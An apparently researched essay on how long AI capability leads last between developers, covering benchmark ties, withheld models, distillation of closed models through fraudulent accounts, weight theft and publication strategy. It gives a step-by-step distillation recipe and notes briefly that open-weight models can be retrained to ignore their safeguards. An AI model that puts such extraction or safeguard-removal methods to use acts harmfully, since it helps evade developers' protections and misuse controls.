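of normal progress. Yet on 17 November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

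The 4.3 months is how long the frontier would normally take to rise by 5 points. It would match OpenAI's response time only if OpenAI had started from its last public model on the day Fable 5.2 came out. OpenAI must already have had GPT-6.2 Astra nearly ready, so its true lag was probably never close to four months.

Other leads have been just as brief. Epoch AI's scores from May 2026 put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released 23 days later, at 153.7. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160, as ProPakistani reported. GPT-6 Astra then took the lead with an initial score of 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Margins of one or two points are well within the scores' uncertainty and may hide larger differences between fields. Lee found Fable 5.1 still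 ahead in software engineering, by 167 to 164.

The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic has narrowed since 2024. Anthropic never led Epoch AI's index between June 2024 and June 2026, and it took five to seven months to match o3. The two companies now alternate in the lead. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that the pair have released a model every 51 days on average since agents became the focus, compared with every 120 days before that.

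It is less clear whether other companies are keeping up. scaling01 found Google behind the leading Chinese developers on the Artificial Analysis index in July. By late November Google had a new model, Gemini 4 Neon. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls it an impressive improvement but still overrated.

Leads this short would matter little even if AI research sped up sharply. In the earlier example of an intelligence explosion, a one-week lead would give the leader only about 1.1 times the follower's effective compute, compared with 4 times for a three-month lead.

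### Unreleased models

Actual leads may be longer than those measured from released models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that the power of AI is outgrowing human control. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (Faisal, 2026), an account of Mills's reporting, reports that the sources describe internal systems far more capable than anything either company has released. Outsiders can't tell from this how many months the leads last.

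OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate that 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Claude Fable 5. If Anthropic also held back Fable 5.1 for 114 days, while Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro as soon as it was ready, Moonshot would have been 178 days behind, even though the releases were 64 days apart.

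Withholding models can also make a gap appear to close. If American companies kept their best models for internal use, as some of their staff now propose, Chinese models could catch up with the best released models while falling further behind the unreleased ones. scaling01 suspected that something like this explained Kimi K3's strong results in July. However, GPT-4 was also held back for a long time, so withholding can explain a narrower gap only if the delays have grown.

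Safety restrictions can lower the leader's public scores too. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, safeguards sent about 8% of the tasks to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5 to the public, so independent evaluators could not score it.

### Reliability, cost and computing power

A model that can complete a task once may not do so reliably. Kimi K3 completed the simulated 20-hour cyberattack in one of ten attempts, while the best publicly released closed models completed it in six or seven. A measure of only whether a model had ever succeeded would show no gap between them.

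High scores also do not guarantee useful work. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their own set of tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two tied at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

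Followers look better when cost is considered. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on the Artificial Analysis index. For cyber tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices. A customer could run V4 Pro about 45 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run, so the older American model might have no lead on a fixed budget.

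For a country, the number of copies of a model it can run also matters. If the United States and China had equally good models that needed the same hardware, the lag would be zero months. But based on Parrack's estimate of their computing power, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies.

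## How do followers acquire what leaders have?

Followers can read a leader's papers, download its open models, train on the outputs of its closed ones, hire its staff or steal from it. They also work things out independently, often after a leader has shown that something is possible. All of these save time, but a follower still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use what it gets.

### Published papers

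In June 2017, eight researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which described a new design for neural networks called the transformer. The dominant design for language at the time, the LSTM (long short-term memory), processes text one word at a time. A transformer processes all the words in a passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel, and calculates how much each word should affect the others.

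Google published the code too. The largest model in the paper took three and a half days to train on eight Nvidia chips, so a university laboratory could repeat the work. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at the scale of 2017, an LSTM needed about 77 times as much computing power as a transformer to predict text equally well.

OpenAI took a year to use the idea. Its first GPT model, from June 2018, was a transformer that it had trained for a month on eight chips. Google released its own transformer, BERT, that October and began using it in its search engine a year later. But OpenAI kept making GPT larger, reached 175 billion parameters with GPT-3 in 2020, and launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Google announced its competing chatbot, Bard, the following February. Google obtained a patent on the transformer in 2019 but isn't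 known to have sued a rival over it.

"Attention Is All You Need" described the transformer in full, so OpenAI got the idea for free. OpenAI still had to find engineers, data and chips, and to bet a lot of money that much larger transformers would be worth building.

### Open weights and code

A follower can download a finished open model in hours. The American start-up Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi (Fortune, 2026). According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% by February 2026. Developers who start from an open model skip the expensive first stage of training, but they still need data and chips for the later stages. They also depend on someone else for the next model unless they can train one from scratch.

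Followers can also copy designs from open releases. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, closely followed the published architecture of DeepSeek's V3. An open model can also generate training data for other models. Sequoia Capital, which invests in AI companies, reports that the American laboratory Thinking Machines trained its model Inkling independently but used text from Kimi K2.5 to start its post-training. So some capabilities now pass from Chinese developers to American ones.

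### Proof of possibility and rediscovery

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering. It also published a few complete examples of the model's reasoning, and charts showing that scores rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning. OpenAI withheld the algorithm, the training data and the size of the model. It also hid the full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

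Rivals learned even from this limited disclosure that the approach worked and what to increase. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares such moments to the first four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has succeeded, others put real effort into doing the same. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, although DeepMind had released little information.

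DeepSeek already had part of what it needed. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, it had published a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model answers the same question several times, a program scores each answer, and each answer *i* receives an advantage of

*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − mean score) / (standard deviation of the scores)

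where *r*<sub>i</sub> is its score. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025 with a paper on how it had made the model. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned to reason from GRPO alone, with rewards only for correct answers and proper formatting. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand worked examples to make its reasoning readable. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's full o1. The paper also described two methods that hadn't worked, which could save other researchers months. But DeepSeek did not release its training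 data or code.

On the same day, Moonshot published a similar recipe for its Kimi k1.5 model. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. His statement is good evidence of rediscovery, since he had no reason to flatter a competitor and OpenAI was accusing DeepSeek of copying at about the same time.

Others reproduced parts of R1 quickly. Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model playing an arithmetic game, for less than $30. Hugging Face started a project to rebuild the missing data and code. A full reproduction was harder. When researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied GRPO to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, it scored 30% on AIME, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reported for a model of the same size. The researchers concluded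 that the R1 paper had probably left out important details. After making several changes they reached 50%, and in March 2025 they published the method, code and data as DAPO.

OpenAI's secrecy therefore gave it a lead of about four months before its rival DeepSeek published a comparable model. After that, anyone with enough chips could learn and use the method from DeepSeek.

### How distillation works

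Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer that wants to distil a closed model usually proceeds like this:

1. It writes prompts that call for the ability it wants, such as fixing faults in software.
2. It sends them to the teacher through an API or an ordinary account and saves the answers.
3. It discards bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
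4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers.
5. It usually continues with reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts.

In the fourth step, the student sees a prompt *x* and the teacher's answer, which consists of tokens *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and so on. The training algorithm adjusts the student's parameters *θ* to minimise

−Σ<sub>t</sub> log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>t−1</sub>)

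which is the usual loss for a language model, with the teacher's text in place of human writing. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total, while one to which it gave 0.1 adds 2.3. Reducing the loss therefore makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote, including the intermediate steps if the teacher shows them.

The original distillation method, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, uses the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gives one word 70% and another 20%, the student learns both figures from a single example. As Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, this isn't possible with closed models because their APIs don't reveal these probabilities. A customer sees only the chosen word, so the student needs many more examples.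 With an open model, a developer can read all the probabilities.

Selling access to a model exposes some of its abilities to copying, because customers can train another model on its answers. A developer can keep the weights on its own machines and hide the model's reasoning, but it has to show customers the answers. Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable because even legitimate customers can turn outputs into training data.

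Distillation can work extremely well. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning by R1, to train several smaller models based on Qwen. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME, far above the 47% that DeepSeek got by applying reinforcement learning directly to a model of that size. But the benefit shrinks as the student gets smaller, as figures that Epoch AI collected show:

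| Model | Parameters in use at once | AIME | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The two largest student models lost slightly more on the science questions than on mathematics, while the two smallest lost more on mathematics. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their developers had in mind and worse elsewhere, particularly on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

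### Accusations against Chinese developers

In January 2025, shortly after the release of R1, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. When *Nature* published the R1 paper that September, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained text generated by OpenAI's models.

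In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic traced the Moonshot accounts partly by matching data to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

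Besides copying Claude's answers, DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade other answers to provide scores for reinforcement learning. It also allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which is a way to get reasoning text when a model's real reasoning is hidden.

In June, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts to hold 28.8 million conversations with Claude in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives the larger counts that Anthropic published in September:

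| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. The agencies called distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy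 and said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it (Caixin Global, 2026). OpenAI then also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to the February accusations when TechInformed reported on them. But the Chinese embassy in Washington said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", TechRadar reported, and China's commerce ministry called the September claims "groundless and legally unsound".

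Outsiders can't check the counts, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter. But it named specific companies, methods and dates, and OpenAI and three government agencies made similar allegations, so large-scale distillation very likely happened.

### How much distillation explains

The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the student models learned. In February, Interconnects estimated that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges came to 150–400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is plenty, since Ai2's Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens in the comparable stage of its training and, according to Epoch AI, about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. Interconnects considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but on the same assumptions, DeepSeek's 14 days in July would have produced 120–300 billion tokens.

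Interconnects still doubted that distillation was crucial to Chinese post-training. In reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts, and a teacher's answers can't replace them. Generating these attempts uses most of the computing power. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the American company Zyphra, which also distils, agrees that distilled data mainly gives a model a starting point before reinforcement learning brings the large gains. Fedasiuk concludes that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

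The claim about Fable 5 is especially hard to judge. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers saw no evidence for it and pointed to K3's technical innovations. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before K3's announcement, so its outputs could have affected at most the last stages of K3's training. Older versions of Claude could have contributed earlier.

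The newsletter Interconnected suggested that independent laboratories need distillation because they lack data, while those inside large technology companies can use data from the group's other businesses. However, Anthropic's largest count is for Alibaba, which has an enormous amount of such data. Distillation may be cheaper than the alternatives, as the Zyphra developer suspects.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer match a broad range of frontier abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. If the factor is 3, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power would perform as if it had three tenths. That is a big help but not the core of everything these companies do, so the agencies' description looks exaggerated.

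Anthropic reported in October that new safeguards had cut the data available to distillers by 90–99%, which may provide a better test of how much distillation matters. If it is as important as the agencies say, Chinese models should fall further behind as their developers run out of recent American outputs. The test will be imperfect because strong open models can now act as teachers instead, as Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today*.

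### Staff, secrets and stolen weights

People who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed and how to rescue a failing training run. All eight inventors of the transformer eventually left Google. Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI and worked on o1, and Aidan Gomez co-founded a competitor, Cohere. Former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded the French company Mistral in April 2023 and released its first model five months later. California, where most leading American laboratories are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, although trade-secret law still applies.

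Staff also move to the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs, and reports that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff movement may therefore help leaders as much as followers, particularly the leaders that can pay the most.

Followers can steal code and detailed designs without anyone changing jobs. In 2024 the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Many of the files concerned Google's AI chips and the software for running large numbers of them. Such secrets are useful only to a company that can build or buy similar equipment.

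Stealing a model's weights would give a follower the most in the shortest time. Copying the 2.8 terabytes of weights of a very large model would take a little over six hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. The thief could then read all the model's output probabilities and train it further, but without the data or methods behind it, would still need its own research programme to build the next model.

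Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had leaked the weights publicly. The American accusations against Chinese developers in 2026 mostly concern model outputs rather than weights. But in written testimony to a US House committee that April, Yusuf Mahmood listed espionage alongside distillation and warned that the methods could escalate with more support from China's security services.

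### What followers can't copy

Epoch AI points out that even a follower that learned all of a leader's methods on the day of a release would need perhaps three months to train a new model, while the leader kept improving. The follower would also need chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Those two companies used much more of their computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they still had to find out what works, despite copying.

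Followers also have to do research to learn how to use what they copy. Interconnects notes that training on a good teacher model's outputs sometimes makes a student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. The ByteDance and Tsinghua researchers had DeepSeek's algorithm and a model of the same size, but they remained 17 points below DeepSeek's score until they solved several problems themselves.

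Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate computing power from know-how. They took 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, its release period and its developer. They found that:

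- computing power explained 77% of the performance of the best model in the first period and 88% in the last
- training compute at the frontier grew about 5,000 times
- methods that the whole field shared made training 7.5 times as efficient
- the most efficient developer got about 61 times as much out of its computing power as small developers did

On these figures, a follower that copied every shared method would still be far from the frontier without many more chips. But Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models. The best model in their data is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6% after an adjustment for guessing. DeepSeek-R1, released a month earlier, had a reported score equivalent to about 82%. R1 needed about a thousandth of GPT-4.5's training compute, according to Epoch AI's estimate for R1 and the rough estimate that Mertens and colleagues used for GPT-4.5. R1 used more computing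 power to answer each question, and its developers may have prepared it better for this kind of test. Even so, a new method can offset a very large advantage in computing power for a while.

Gundlach and colleagues studied whether better algorithms help developers with little computing power. They trained small transformers and LSTMs at different scales and found that the transformer's error falls faster as computing power grows. Suppose the part of the error that training can remove shrinks in proportion to *C*<sup>−*a*</sup> for LSTMs and *C*<sup>−*b*</sup> for transformers, where *C* is computing power and *b* is larger than *a*. The number of times less computing power that a transformer needs to match an LSTM trained with *C* is then proportional to

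*C*<sup>1 − *a*/*b*</sup>

so it increases with scale. Extrapolating to the frontier of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from the transformer at 352 times and the gain from all the innovations they examined at about 3,360 times. At a very small scale, all of this progress might be worth only about 20 times.

The largest model tested had 29 million parameters, so this is a long extrapolation. If it is roughly right, a published algorithm helps a small developer much less than it helps a large one. Small developers may also miss a valuable idea because its benefits hardly show in the experiments they can afford.

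Distillation partly explains why small models seem to need so much less computing power than before. In data from Mertens and colleagues, the computing power that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold. The most efficient model to reach that score was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and using the original as the teacher. The compute figure for Minitron matches that last step alone and leaves out the computing power used to train the teacher. Models of this kind spread existing abilities widely, but someone with far more computing power has to develop those abilities first.

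Computing power may also matter more as AI does more of the research. Epoch AI expects leading companies to run more copies of the best models on their own research than followers can, which could widen the capability gap even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

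## Why do AI developers publish or withhold their work?

Followers learn a lot from what leaders disclose, so a developer that publishes usually helps its competitors, though it may still gain more than it loses. Its loss from a disclosure is roughly the number of months the disclosure takes off its lead, multiplied by the value of each month. A developer that is far behind has no lead to lose, and one that doesn't sell access to its models loses little revenue when others copy them. This explains much, but not all, of which developers have been open and when.

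### Private reasons to disclose

One reason AI developers publish is to attract researchers. Researchers build a reputation by publishing, and Bostrom argued in 2016 that this matters most to talented young researchers, who gain most from showing what they can do. A laboratory that wants to hire them therefore has a selfish reason to let them publish. Krakovna made a similar point about code, which researchers like to share for recognition.

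Bostrom also mentions "absorptive capacity", the ability to understand and use other people's research, which a company can only maintain by doing original research itself. This explains why a company might pay for research that its rivals can copy. On its own, it is a reason to do research rather than to publish it, although staff who present their work at conferences also hear about other people's.

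A company may also release a model because it sells something that becomes more valuable when models are free. Lambert describes this motive as a wish to "commoditize their complements", where a complement is a product that customers need alongside the company's own. Suppose a task is worth $100 to a customer and requires both a model and rented computers. If the model costs $60, a cloud company can charge at most $40 for the computers. If the model is free, it can charge up to $100, though other cloud companies will compete for the same customer. A free model also hurts rivals that depend on selling models.

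Finally, an open model can become a standard. If thousands of programmers write software for one family of models, the next model in that family will work with their software at release. Outsiders will also fix faults and adapt the model to new chips without charging.

### Private reasons to withhold

Revenue is the obvious reason for secrecy. A company that spends billions on a model and earns the money back by selling access can't let rivals offer the same thing cheaply. Bostrom cites the economist Joseph Schumpeter's argument that the profits from a temporary monopoly pay for innovation.

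Fear of misuse is another reason to withhold a model's weights. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, and users can train the model to ignore its safeguards. Because withholding weights is often both cautious and profitable, outsiders find it hard to tell which motive led a company to do it.

Disclosure can also help people who want to sue. In February 2023, Meta's paper on its LLaMA model listed the training data, which included Books3, a collection of pirated books. Writers who sued Meta that July cited the paper as evidence. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published later the same month, did not name the sources of its training data. Meta may also have had commercial reasons for leaving them out, but it did face a legal risk. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic settled a similar case for $1.5 billion.

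Governments can encourage or discourage publication. Some laws now require developers to publish information, but Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that legislation and voluntary commitments increasingly favour non-public disclosure. In the United States, developers of open models also have to consider whether the government will continue to allow such models. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, thinks that vague federal oversight could lead to a ban on the most capable open models.

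### OpenAI from 2015 to 2025

OpenAI began as a non-profit that would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015). Three weeks later its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Elon Musk, one of its co-chairs, that it would make sense to "start being less open" as AI came closer. Sutskever worried that capability could jump very suddenly and that, if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help anyone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. In the text that Internal Tech Emails reproduces, he still favoured sharing everything in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

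OpenAI (2024) published part of this exchange after Musk sued it. In the same post, OpenAI explains that its leaders realised in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise. A company that raises that much eventually needs something to sell. Yet in its April 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that it would publish less because of "safety and security concerns", and did not give competition as a reason.

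The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 fits the charter's explanation best, because OpenAI had no product to protect. It held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or flood social media. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI meanwhile gave four outside research groups early access to study misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text. Its staff monitored forums for three kinds of abuser: unskilled people, programmers who might build spam tools, and well-funded groups such as those working for states.

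They found some talk of misuse among the first two groups but no serious attempts, and could see little of what the third group was doing. They believed the press coverage that followed OpenAI's announcement had prompted the talk.

OpenAI's decision to withhold the largest version of GPT-2 didn't stop others from building similar models. A student in Munich replicated GPT-2 and decided not to publish the result, but students at Brown University released a similar model, partly to show that replication was feasible. By November, when OpenAI released the largest version, Solaiman and colleagues had concluded that withholding it was no longer a valid strategy because motivated people could rebuild it.

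OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020. In March 2023, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Sutskever, who had argued for secrecy on safety grounds seven years earlier, told The Verge at the time that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". His statement is unusually direct evidence about motive.

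OpenAI partly changed course after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Eleven days later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In August it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, under a permissive licence. Before the release, its researchers trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and published the results. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched the more capable GPT-5 and kept it closed.

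| OpenAI model | Size and design | Training compute | Training data | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | Published | Published | Named | Released |
| GPT-2 (2019) | Published | Withheld | Described but not released | Released over nine months |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Published | Published | Sources and their shares listed | Withheld |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Withheld | Withheld | One general sentence | Withheld |
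| gpt-oss (2025) | Published | Published | General description | Released |

### Google DeepMind's publication rules

Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made publishing harder. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the changes were meant to protect the company's competitive advantage. One researcher told the Financial Times that they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now.

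*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind's new rules included a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers about generative AI. Researchers also found it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. Many recent leads between companies have lasted less than six months, so the embargo could protect an idea for most of its commercial life.

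If Bostrom was right about reputation, the new rules should have made hiring harder. According to the analytics firm Zeki Data, DeepMind made 49% of research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, and 18.6% in 2025–26. Worldwide, its ratio of researchers and engineers hired to those who left fell from about 12 to 1 in mid-2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have contributed to these declines.

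However, other explanations look stronger. Current and former staff told Nolan about better pay elsewhere, the appeal of shares in private companies that might go public, low morale and frustration with Google's place in the AI race. Anthropic also keeps its training methods secret, yet in 2025 it hired 22 researchers and engineers for every one who left, and it hired a quarter of the people who left DeepMind in the past year. Freedom to publish may still attract people who want an academic career, but a company can evidently recruit and keep staff without it if it offers enough money and the chance to work on the best models.

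### Meta and Amazon

In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg explained why Meta released Llama openly. Meta didn't sell access to models, so giving Llama away cost it little revenue. Zuckerberg also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed model, because Apple's rules had constrained what Meta could build for phones. He hoped Llama would become a standard that outsiders would improve. He added that AI was so competitive that releasing any one model would not give away a large advantage.

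This reasoning gets weaker as a company approaches the frontier, and Meta's behaviour changed accordingly. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark without releasing the weights. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reported that the model was closing the gap with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in independent tests. Fortune (2026) called Muse Spark even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, because Meta gave programmers access only through a private preview for selected partners. Meta hoped to open later versions.

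Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that Meta returned to open weights that August with a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a single chip. Zuckerberg now argued for a "balance of power as the foundation of safety". By October Meta had also released Muse Spark Open. Its licence requires businesses that earn more than $20 million and sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with Meta, so Meta can still claim revenue that it said in 2024 it didn't need.

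Amazon's motives for releasing Ergo in December 2026 are clearer. Amazon (2026) explains that customers wanted the control that comes with running a model on their own hardware and adapting it with their own data. But Amazon is also well placed to earn money from people who use Ergo, because although anyone can download the model, Amazon sells it through its cloud service. Millward's *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (2026) reports that a faster version on Amazon's own chips produces 2,200 tokens a second, compared with a little over 400 for the standard one. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Amazon optimised the model for those chips and that it was unclear how easily others could run it at first.

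Ergo and Muse Spark Open both trailed Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, so neither model's developer gave up a lead by releasing it openly. In Amazon's own tests on unpublished software tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 85% of the time, Ergo 65% and Muse Spark Open 28%.

### Why Chinese companies release their weights

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in July 2024 that secrecy offers only temporary protection when a technology is changing so fast, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and what they had learned. In his view, the company lost nothing by publishing and gained respect, which helped it attract talent.

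Justin Wong, an engineer who worked on Moonshot's Kimi K2, openly gave publicity as a reason for releasing the model's weights. In a July 2025 blog post, he wrote that a closed K2 would have received much less attention, and that outsiders had adapted the model to run on other hardware within a day. Releasing the weights also forced Moonshot to make the model itself good, since other people had to be able to get the same results with it.

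Larger companies have other businesses that open models can support. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that the company earns money from open models through its cloud service, because users need somewhere to run them. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, defended closed models in 2024, when Baidu was among China's leading AI developers. In February 2025, after DeepSeek overtook Baidu, he told investors that opening the best models could greatly help adoption. Baidu released the weights of Ernie 4.5 that June.

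Chinese companies probably also publish their models for two reasons that they discuss less. Foreign businesses that would never send confidential data to a server in China can run a Chinese model on their own machines. And a developer with too few chips to serve customers around the world can let hosting companies do it.

Most of the strongest Chinese models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, were still open in December 2026, although Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. But licences have become stricter. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June under the permissive MIT licence and GLM-5.3 in August under a custom licence that requires a security review for companies above a $10 billion threshold. MiniMax M3's licence has a $20 million revenue threshold, like Kimi K3's. DeepSeek still uses the MIT licence. The models become more valuable as they approach the frontier, and some of their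 developers have started to keep part of that value for themselves.

### Measuring disclosure

The best-known measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a developer discloses the size of its model, the computing power used in training or its main sources of data. A developer's score is the number of indicators it satisfies.

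| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Source of information | Public documents | Reports from the companies | Company reports for seven, public documents for six |

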